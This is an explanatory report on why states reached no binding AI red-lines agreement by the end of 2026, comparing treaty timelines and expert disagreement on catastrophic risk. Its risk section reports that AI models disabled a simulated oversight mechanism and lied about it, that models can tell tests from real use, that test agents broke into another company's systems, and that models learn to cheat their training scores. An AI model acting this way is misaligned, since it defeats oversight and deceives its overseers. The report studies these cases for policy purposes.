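# Why There Was No Binding International Agreement on AI Red Lines by the End of 2026

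## What was asked for, and how far governments got

An AI red line is a limit on what AI systems may do, or on what people may use them for, that holds whatever the benefits of crossing it. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, former heads of state and other public figures asked governments to agree on a set of red lines by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, states had not reached a binding agreement or opened a general negotiation on one. Since 2023 they had produced several declarations, a UN scientific panel, a UN dialogue and one treaty on AI and human rights.

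### Narrow lines, broad lines and binding agreements

Red lines differ widely in how much they would forbid. A narrow red line bans one specific use or behaviour, such as AI deciding to launch nuclear weapons, generating sexual images of children, or helping anyone to build a biological weapon. A broad red line limits the development of AI itself. Examples are a cap on the computation used to train a model, a ban on building superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task), and a ban on developing any system that its operators could not shut down at once if they lost control of it. Most AI companies could follow the narrow lines with almost no change to their work. The broad ones would slow or stop the most advanced work whatever its purpose, so the two kinds may have failed for different reasons.

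Supporters of red lines also distinguish between banning uses and banning behaviours. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, explains the difference by who must comply. A ban on a use restrains the person who deploys the system, though the system itself may well be capable of that use. Under a ban on a behaviour, the developer must build a system that will not behave that way even when instructed to, and must demonstrate this before release.

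An agreement is binding when it creates obligations under international law for the states that accept it. A state that ignores a declaration or a pledge breaks no legal duty. In November 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which calls for a prohibition on social scoring and mass surveillance by AI. Two narrow red lines therefore had near-universal formal support. But *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) reported that fewer than a quarter of those states had worked with UNESCO to put its policy tools into practice, and that the others faced no repercussions.

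### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which they launched on 22 September 2025 to coincide with the 80th session of the UN General Assembly. The call urges governments "to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" and to have those lines in operation, with robust enforcement mechanisms, by the end of 2026.

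More than 200 individuals and 50 organisations had signed at the launch. The campaign later counted over 300 individuals and 90 organisations, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Among the signatories are former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing also signed, as did senior staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The best-known politicians on the list are former leaders and serving legislators, who cannot commit a state to negotiate.

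The organisers left the choice of lines open. They gave ten examples, six uses of AI and four behaviours of AI systems, but endorsed none, saying that scientists and diplomats would have to work out the definitions together. Most of the examples were narrow. They included nuclear command, lethal autonomous weapons, and AI systems that pass themselves off as human or copy themselves without permission. None was a cap on training or a ban on superintelligence. The requirement that operators can always terminate a system came closest to a broad line.

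In the six months after the launch the organisers held six workshops in five countries. They report that the same six areas of risk came up every time:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- the safety of children

They see this as a potential convergence on what counts as unacceptable. It is some evidence of that, but people who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to favour them, and a list of risk areas is far from a list of prohibitions.

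The OECD site's post describes the request as one for an "international political agreement", which is easier to reach than a treaty. Leaders can adopt a political agreement at a summit and have it take effect the same day. A treaty needs a legal text on which states have settled every clause, and then the consent of each state under its own constitution. By the end of 2026 the organisers hoped for either a General Assembly resolution that welcomed a set of red lines and invited negotiations, or a joint statement by ministers of willing states that launched talks on a binding treaty. The treaty itself would come after the deadline. The campaign also demanded robust enforcement, but a political statement gives nobody the power to enforce it, and the campaign never fully resolved this conflict. The conflict mattered little to the outcome, because by early December 2026 governments had reached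 neither a treaty nor a political agreement on red lines, and had not launched negotiations.

### The stages of making a treaty

A multilateral treaty usually passes through five stages.

1. *A shared view of the problem.* Enough governments come to believe that a danger exists and that no state can deal with it alone.
2. *A proposal.* A state, a group of states or an international body suggests what an agreement should contain.
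3. *A negotiating mandate.* States formally decide to start negotiating a treaty text, and name the forum and the subject.
4. *A negotiated text.* Delegations settle the wording, adopt it and open it for signature.
5. *Ratification.* States consent to be bound, typically after a vote in parliament, and the treaty enters into force once enough of them have done so.

The third stage is easy to overlook but matters a great deal, because governments then have diplomats negotiating a draft and a reason to explain themselves if they withdraw. Until that stage, they can praise an idea for years without consequence.

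Governments had not reached a binding agreement on AI red lines by the end of 2026, but the first stage towards one was well advanced if judged by the attention they gave AI. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, found that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements made during the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, compared with five delegations' statements four years earlier. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, later put the number of leaders who raised it at 135. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Speeches are weak evidence of a shared view, however. The most prominent themes were control, accountability and equitable access, and a government worried about access to AI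 may want something quite different from one worried about losing control of it.

There were also proposals, but they were cautious. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Frontier AI meant the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa were among the first states to join. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The text did not call for negotiations to create that institution, and it did not list things that AI must never do.

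### The Secretary-General's call of November 2026

The most prominent proposal came two months later from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General. On 23 November 2026, at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, he called on member states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". The framework would cover shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that lack the means to apply these measures, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) that he wanted states to develop it within a year.

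None of these elements is a prohibition, and the framework would not bind anyone. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", Gill told reporters before the summit, describing it as something countries could use to build their own safety arrangements. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), which quotes him, also reports that the organisers planned no negotiated outcome and kept military uses of AI off the agenda. If states did everything Guterres asked and met his deadline, they would have a voluntary framework by November 2027.

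His choice of words was probably deliberate, because he used stronger ones elsewhere. The following day, he repeated the call for a framework to the Security Council and urged states to launch negotiations on a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He was asking for a mandate to negotiate one narrow red line, but only for discussion of frontier AI in general. Only states could grant a mandate in either case, and his term was to end in December.

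### What already existed

The General Assembly had adopted several resolutions on AI. The United States drafted one, adopted in March 2024, that promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. China proposed another, adopted in July 2024, on helping countries that lack AI capacity. Both passed without a vote. Like nearly all Assembly resolutions, they are recommendations.

A further resolution in August 2025 set up two bodies, neither of which can negotiate a treaty. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence for all member states, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives them a place to discuss it. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, where the panel presented a preliminary report warning that safeguards were failing to keep pace with the technology, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

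The one binding text is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, produced it. Parties agree to keep activities throughout the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The obligations apply in full to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. Each party must also address the risks from other companies' AI activities, but may choose how.

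The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. These exemptions exclude much of what the red lines under discussion would cover, since nuclear launch and autonomous weapons are matters of defence, and a frontier model is trained before anyone can use it.

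The convention also contains no list of prohibitions. Article 16 obliges each party to assess the need for a moratorium or a ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, so a state can comply by making the assessment and deciding against either. The OECD site's post therefore overstates what the parties accepted when it says the convention includes a moratorium on AI that is incompatible with human rights.

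The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Irish Tech News listed the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the European Union among the first signatories. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026, and China is not one of them.

Ratification has gone more slowly. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards the three. The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists no date of entry into force beside that ratification, and the convention was not in force as of mid-June 2026. Roberts and colleagues had already noted in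 2024 that Council of Europe conventions tend to gather ratifications slowly, and that states with no part in the drafting have in the past refused to join and pressed for a UN process instead.

### Earlier explanations

In the same article, Roberts and colleagues name three barriers to strong global governance of AI. The article appeared well before the Global Call, so its account of the general difficulty does not rely on hindsight.

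The first is competition between states. With no authority above them, governments cannot be sure that others will keep an agreement, and this doubt matters more when a technology promises both wealth and military advantage. For example, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and a Chinese delegate then told the Security Council that such controls hurt the prospects for cooperation.

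The second barrier is the state of international institutions. They have more members than their founders planned for, they adapt slowly, and their mandates overlap, so governments and companies can choose whichever forum suits them.

The third obstacle was disagreement over priorities. The European Union preferred new regulation, the United States preferred lighter regulation, and China preferred a mixture of industry self-discipline and targeted rules. Experts disagreed about whether to put present harms such as bias ahead of possible threats to human survival.

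Roberts and colleagues concluded that a central agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency was not viable, and that governments would do better to coordinate existing institutions. Events since then fit that forecast fairly well, but the article doesn't fully explain the absence of red lines. Roberts and colleagues were assessing a powerful new institution with a wide remit, and a ban on AI control of nuclear launch needs much less than that. They also observe that the capacity to build advanced AI is so concentrated that agreement between China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to mitigate the main risks, which ought to make a deal easier than in fields such as health. Nor do they rank the three barriers, so a reader cannot tell which of them would have to be overcome.

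The campaign's supporters point to different obstacles. According to the post on the OECD site, the two challenges are to define each red line precisely enough to test and to get developers to prove that their systems will not cross it. The post acknowledges that developers "probably" cannot prove this for current language models. Other possible reasons for the lack of an agreement include lobbying by companies, American opposition to global rules, and a shortage of time.

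### Four tests for a cause

There are many explanations, nearly all of them plausible. Four questions help distinguish a decisive cause from an obstacle that happened to be present.

1. *Did the cause operate?* The record of 2023 to 2026 has to show it affecting what governments did, for instance in the reasons a delegation gave for refusing a text.
2. *Would its removal have produced an agreement by the deadline?* A cause can be real and still make no difference, if something else would have stopped the agreement anyway.
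3. *Does it block narrow and broad lines alike?* The commercial value of frontier AI gives a government a reason to refuse a cap on training. It gives hardly any reason to refuse a ban on AI-generated images of child abuse, so the absence of a binding agreement on that needs some other explanation.
4. *Did any past treaty succeed despite it?* The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War, and that middle powers and civil society secured the 1997 treaty against landmines without the largest military powers. Precedents like these show that hostility between great powers, or their absence, does not rule out a treaty. They leave open whether an obstacle that earlier negotiators overcame on its own can still be fatal in combination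 with others.

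## How long treaties take

States rarely finish a treaty quickly, so the lack of a binding agreement may need no special explanation. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* set a deadline a little over 15 months after its launch, and few past treaties were completed in that time.

### Ten treaties and their dates

The table gives three dates for each of ten agreements: the first serious warning or proposal, the negotiating mandate, and the adoption of the text.

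| Agreement | First warning or proposal | Negotiating mandate | Adoption of the text | Proposal to text | Mandate to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | November 1965 | June 1968 | 9 years 8 months | 2 years 7 months |
| Law of the Sea Convention | November 1967 | December 1970 | April 1982 | 14 years 6 months | 11 years 4 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968 | December 1969 | December 1971 | 3 years 4 months | 2 years |
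| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1984 | September 1992 | about 24 years | about 8 years |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | 1974 | March 1985 | September 1987 | about 13 years | 2 years 6 months |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 1991 | October 1996 | September 1997 | about 6 years | 11 months |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 1997 | December 2016 | July 2017 | about 20 years | under 7 months |
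| Convention on Cluster Munitions | November 2003 | February 2007 | May 2008 | 4 years 6 months | 15 months |
| UN Cybercrime Convention | October 2017 | December 2019 | December 2024 | 7 years 2 months | 5 years |
| Council of Europe AI convention | September 2019 | 2022 | May 2024 | 4 years 8 months | about 2 years |

Some treaties have a clear starting point. The United Nations' *Договор о нераспространении ядерного оружия, 1968 год* (2012), a Russian-language history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, begins with a draft resolution that Ireland submitted on 17 October 1958. Ireland asked only for a committee to study the danger of proliferation, and the General Assembly adopted no resolution on the subject that year. The Assembly called for negotiations on a treaty in November 1965 and endorsed the finished text in June 1968. Treves's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* traces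 that convention to a 1967 speech about seabed minerals by Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo.

Other dates depend on judgement, especially those for chemical weapons. Sweden put the subject on the agenda of the Geneva disarmament conference in 1968, according to NACWC's *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history published by the Indian authority that implements the convention. A late working paper of the Conference on Disarmament, as the Geneva body was later called, dates the discussion from 1961 and the formal mandate from 1983. OPCW (2020), from the organisation that oversees the convention, reports that the conference set up a working group in 1980 and asked it to draft a ban in 1984. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counts 12 years of negotiations. The table uses the year in which the group received its drafting task, but the negotiation took far longer than 15 months by any of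 these counts.

For the remaining treaties, the first date is that of the earliest clear warning, proposal or organised campaign. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy ozone. Costa Rica circulated a model treaty against nuclear weapons at the UN in 1997. Campaigners founded a coalition against cluster munitions in 2003. Russia sent the UN a draft cybercrime convention in 2017, and the Council of Europe set up a committee in 2019 to study whether an AI treaty was feasible.

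### Counting the treaties that took 15 months or less

None of the ten treaties went from first proposal to adopted text in 15 months. The Biological Weapons Convention was the fastest at 3 years and 4 months, and the median was more than 8 years.

Three of the treaties went from mandate to text within 465 days, the time between the launch of the Global Call and the end of 2026. The nuclear weapons ban and the landmine ban did so comfortably, while the cluster munitions ban was adopted 462 days after states committed to it in Oslo. The median from mandate to text was almost two and a half years. The Montreal Protocol would also fall within 465 days if the count started at the first negotiating session, in December 1986, instead of at the decision to negotiate.

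The landmine ban is the closest match for the Global Call's timetable. According to the United Nations (2010), Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended a conference in Ottawa in October 1996 by calling for states to negotiate and sign a treaty by the end of 1997. Like the Global Call, he allowed about 15 months. CMAC's *Anti-Personnel Landmines*, a page from Cambodia's mine clearance agency, recounts that delegations concluded the text in Oslo on 18 September 1997 and 122 governments signed it in December. If Axworthy's speech counts as the first proposal, one treaty in ten passes even the harder test.

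The Global Call of September 2025 is probably better compared with the start of the landmine campaign in 1991 than with Axworthy's speech in 1996. Six non-governmental organisations started organising that campaign in 1991, according to a timeline on the Military Wiki, a volunteer-edited site. Axworthy was a minister speaking to governments that had come to discuss a ban. By November 1996 Austria had circulated a draft text, and a core group of ten states was promoting it, according to the archived website of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention. The Global Call had no government behind it, no draft and no agreed list of prohibitions.

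Ratification then takes more time. None of the ten treaties entered into force within 15 months of adoption. The Montreal Protocol was the fastest, at 15 months and 16 days. The Biological Weapons Convention took more than three years, and the Law of the Sea Convention more than twelve. To be in force by the end of 2026, a binding agreement would therefore have had to be ratified faster than any treaty in the table.

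### An earlier starting point

The count for governments may need to start earlier than September 2025, because they had been meeting about the dangers of advanced AI since November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. That start date gives them 38 months to the end of 2026. The Biological Weapons Convention took 40 months from proposal to adoption, so on this count too, a finished treaty would have been slightly faster than any in the table. The earlier start date is also a strict one, since the declaration governments adopted at Bletchley was non-binding and proposed no treaty.

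Autonomous weapons are an exception, because the time treaties usually take is a weak excuse for the lack of a binding agreement on this narrow red line. States began discussing these weapons at the UN in 2014, and António Guterres was still asking for a negotiating mandate in November 2026. Six of the ten treaties went from first proposal to adopted text in less time than that.

### Two biases in the comparison

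All ten negotiations succeeded, which makes treaties look faster than they are. A failed negotiation has no adoption date, so a list like this one leaves it out. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, convened a general disarmament conference in 1932. Tuzmukhamedov's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* says the conference produced no legal document and idled until states formally ended it in 1937. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention later tried and failed to negotiate a protocol for verifying compliance with it. In 1960 a UN conference met for almost six weeks to settle how far a state's territorial sea extends, but according to Treves it could not make any substantive decision. States agreed on 12 miles in 1982. If just these three failures were added to the list, the share of negotiations that produced a treaty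 quickly would fall from three in ten to three in thirteen.

The three fast treaties were also unusual. Each banned a single type of weapon, and their sponsors saved time by not waiting for the states most likely to object. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, and no nuclear-armed state took part in negotiating the nuclear ban.

Among treaties that both superpowers supported, the Biological Weapons Convention was the quickest, taking two years from its mandate. Diplomats had narrowed its subject. Disarmament talks had long treated chemical and biological weapons together, without result, and UNODA credits a 1968 British working paper with helping to break the impasse by proposing to deal with biological weapons first. The convention has only 15 articles and no verification system. Tuzmukhamedov notes that it is barely half as long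 as a single article of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which includes inspections and took another 21 years.

The Law of the Sea Convention covered every use of the oceans in one package, and its negotiators sought consensus among some 160 states. After more than eight years of sessions, they still had to vote because the United States under Ronald Reagan had changed its position on seabed mining. Industrialised countries joined in large numbers only after a 1994 agreement amended the seabed mining provisions, and the United States has never joined.

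These cases suggest that willing states could plausibly have agreed to ban one use of AI within 15 months of deciding to negotiate. But negotiating a limit on AI development that bound both the United States and China would have been more like the slower cases, and nothing in the table suggests that states could have finished by the deadline.

### Why the length of negotiations does not explain their absence

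Governments had not begun a general negotiation by early December 2026. The elapsed time alone does not make this unusual. None of the ten treaties obtained a mandate within 15 months of the first proposal. The Biological Weapons Convention took 16 months, the Non-Proliferation Treaty seven years, and the Chemical Weapons Convention about 16 years.

But once states have a mandate to negotiate, much of the delay is work on the text. The United States and the Soviet Union each submitted their own draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1965, did not produce matching texts until August 1967, and then revised them for months in response to other states. The law of the sea conference held eleven sessions, and six language groups checked that the text matched across languages. Agreeing on a mandate requires no comparable work, since one General Assembly resolution or one joint statement by willing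 ministers is enough.

Delay before a mandate therefore usually means that governments are unwilling or busy with something else. The United Nations' history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty supports this reading. In 1959 the General Assembly asked a ten-nation disarmament committee to consider how to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The committee met in Geneva for more than three months in 1960 but never took up the question. The process moved quickly once the superpowers wanted a treaty. The United States submitted its draft in August 1965, the Soviet Union followed in September, and the Assembly called for negotiations in November.

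Governments can also act without years of preparation when they think a problem is urgent. In December 2021, about two years after COVID-19 appeared, they agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty, according to a post on The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance. The negotiation then took more than three years.

The time a treaty normally takes therefore explains why states had no finished AI treaty by the end of 2026, but not why they weren't negotiating one. Moving the deadline to the end of 2028 would have helped only if governments had used the extra two years to negotiate, and something other than a lack of time was keeping them from starting.

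### When AI moves faster than diplomacy

Supporters of red lines can reasonably reply that if AI develops faster than governments negotiate, negotiating at the normal speed is itself a failure. The organisers of the Global Call chose 2026 because they expected opportunities for effective action to dwindle. They cite a forecast with a median date of 2027 for AI systems that can copy themselves and spread across the internet unaided. A negotiation that began in January 2027 and took the median time would produce a text in mid-2029, which states would then have to ratify.

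AI infrastructure is also built quickly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that a company completed one frontier data centre in around four months, and estimates that American AI models lead China's by about seven months. Several generations of hardware and models could be released while delegations negotiated the text of a treaty.

The reply is right that a treaty can be on a normal schedule and still arrive too late to prevent the harm. But this is a judgement about how serious the delay is, and it doesn't explain what caused it. The difference in speed between AI development and treaty-making could be a cause if governments declined to negotiate because they expected any text to be out of date by the time they finished. That worry would be reasonable for a numerical cap on training, but much less so for a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, which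 would mean the same thing whatever the model.

Treaties can also be written to last. The Biological Weapons Convention covers any biological agent, in types and quantities that have no justification for peaceful purposes, rather than a list of specific agents, so a newly engineered one falls under the ban without an amendment. For limits on AI development, Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for relaxing them. States could then agree to the limits before deciding when to lift them.

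The speed of diplomacy also varies. States adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl disaster. President George H. W. Bush obtained agreement on a one-year deadline for finishing the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the negotiators met it. But that deadline came late in the negotiations. Delegations had been revising a shared draft since the mid-1980s and, according to the working paper from the final stage, had mostly resolved the main issues. The call that the leaders of Norway and Finland published in September 2026 included no draft treaty that such a deadline could speed up.

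## Disagreement among scientists about catastrophic risk

Governments accept burdensome limits more readily when experts agree that a danger is real. That agreement helps ministers justify the limits to voters and makes it embarrassing to refuse them in front of other governments. When experts disagree, a government that dislikes a proposed limit can ask for more research, which is easy and sounds responsible. According to this explanation, states had not agreed on binding red lines by the end of 2026 because scientists still disagreed about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

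Scientists dispute whether a catastrophic loss of control over AI is likely, how soon it could happen, and which measures would prevent it. A scientist's answer to one of these questions doesn't determine their answers to the others. Someone who thinks the danger is grave but decades away has little reason to want a treaty in 2026, and someone who thinks it is imminent may doubt that a treaty would help.

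### What the international assessments established

Governments have set up two large assessments of the evidence. The first, the International AI Safety Report, grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contribute, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and enough access to do harm.

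Experiments had already shown early forms of the ability and tendency to evade human oversight. Models could often tell a test from real use, and in one laboratory study some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Bengio and colleagues still concluded that the AI systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, because they failed at long tasks and could not combine the necessary skills. They had too little evidence to tell whether such behaviour would become dangerous as systems improved. Their evidence stopped before December 2025, and AI agents have since learned to handle much longer tasks.

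Experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI barely changed between the 2025 and 2026 editions of the *International AI Safety Report*. The 2025 edition described some experts who thought loss of control implausible, some who thought it likely, and some who gave it a modest likelihood but considered it severe enough to merit attention. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues described a similar range and attributed it to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will behave and where people will deploy it.

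The second assessment comes from the UN's scientific panel. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, the General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026. They include researchers from the United States, China, Russia and Iran, who serve in a personal capacity. In its preliminary report that July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions. Members broadly agreed on the text, though none had to endorse every point. That is a good deal of agreement among citizens of rival states about the weakness of safeguards, but the panel gave no probability of disaster.

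The panel went a little further in September, after AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel as well as the Safety Report, said that a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together outside a laboratory (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The panel's brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. The panel did not treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

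The brief defines loss of control more loosely than the Safety Report does, as any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI's agents arguably met that definition for a time, but they did not meet the stricter one, because people stopped them. Some of the apparent disagreement about loss of control is therefore about how to define it.

A government that preferred to wait also had an official reason to do so, because the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) was not due to publish its first comprehensive report until 2027, after the deadline in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*.

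### What researchers say when asked for a number

The largest survey of AI researchers on this risk is now three years old. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question was how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures. In the preprint of the survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

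Critics doubt that these numbers represent the field. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He was one of about 20,000 researchers invited, and declined because he thought many of the questions took the existential threat for granted. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports in its *FAQ* that four differently worded questions produced similar medians, three of 5% and one of 10%. This addresses the concern about wording, but not the possibility that worried researchers were more inclined to answer. Only about one in seven of those invited took part.

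The choice of sample can change the result a lot. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the mean answer was 50.5%. People who go to such an event are presumably more worried than most. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with basic AI safety concepts. This could mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, or that people who already worry are more likely to learn them. Even so, 78% of the experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

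The newest figures come from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), which reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among human researchers. The models were trained on human writing, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The human answers used for comparison dated from 2023, before most of the progress that now worries people.

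Both sides of the treaty debate can find support in the literature on catastrophic risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, asserts a broad consensus that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international statement of research priorities, notes a lack of consensus on how likely loss of control is. These claims are compatible, because a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% thinks it is unlikely but well worth preventing. Whether a 5% chance of extinction justifies expensive limits depends on how much risk to accept, which further research on AI will not settle.

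### How soon, and what to do

Forecasts of timing have shifted quickly. The combined forecast of researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put that date 13 years later.

Some prominent researchers now expect a crisis much sooner. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026), Christiano's reasoning is that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for being helpful, and that models are learning to cheat the scoring. Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was nearer than people had expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

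Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published a very different view that month, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving fast and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they do not assume this will lead to superintelligence, and they think AI's effects will arrive as fast as people and organisations change. They would focus on reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

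That argument is persuasive about work and public services, where AI changes little until organisations adopt it, but less so about an agent that breaks out of its test environment, which can happen without anyone adopting it. The 2026 incidents support the mechanism in Christiano's forecast, but people regained control each time, and the step from those incidents to a takeover within three years is a personal judgement. The two camps are working from much the same evidence. Hinton and Narayanan were both senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, and Kapoor and Bommasani belonged to its writing group.

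Disagreement about remedies may be a bigger obstacle to a treaty than disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is, because a government could accept that the danger was real and still not know what to ask other states to give up. Grace and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that work on reducing the risks deserved higher priority. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counted over 40 types of governance instrument and found little evidence of how well they work in practice. Bengio and colleagues thought it was hard to identify the point at which a model becomes dangerous enough to warrant mandatory safeguards.

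### How states agreed to protect the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is the best test of whether unsettled science prevents a treaty. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact. Molina and Rowland argued that ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The reaction does not use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Nobody had observed any such loss when they gave their warning.

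The industry fought the idea. DuPont, the largest producer, called it unproven, and promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making the chemicals if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway banned most CFC sprays in the following years, but demand for CFCs for other uses grew. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of more than 16%, but by 1984 its estimate had fallen to between 2% and 4%. Governments that wanted to wait had a respectable reason to. In March 1985 states adopted a first convention on the ozone layer, in which they promised research and cooperation but no cuts.

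Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this ozone hole, and scientists disagreed about the cause. Some blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others suspected the solar cycle or changes in air circulation.

Scientists had not yet settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole when 24 states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Research aircraft were flying into the hole from southern Chile that month. Two weeks after the signing, the scientists announced their first results, which strongly implicated chlorine. An international review did not confirm that ozone was declining over the populated northern latitudes until March 1988. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator,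 later wrote that the treaty had imposed real costs to prevent dangers that rested on theory.

States managed this partly by agreeing to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century rather than ban them. They also committed to reviewing the limits against new evidence at least every four years. In 1990, when the science was much firmer, they agreed to phase the chemicals out completely.

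Substitutes also made the decision easier, although they were not yet on sale for most uses. DuPont had largely shelved its search for them around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it indicated that it could have them ready in about five years if there was a market. The protocol created that market. American producers feared stricter rules at home and preferred a treaty that also bound their European competitors. Within days of the March 1988 review, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

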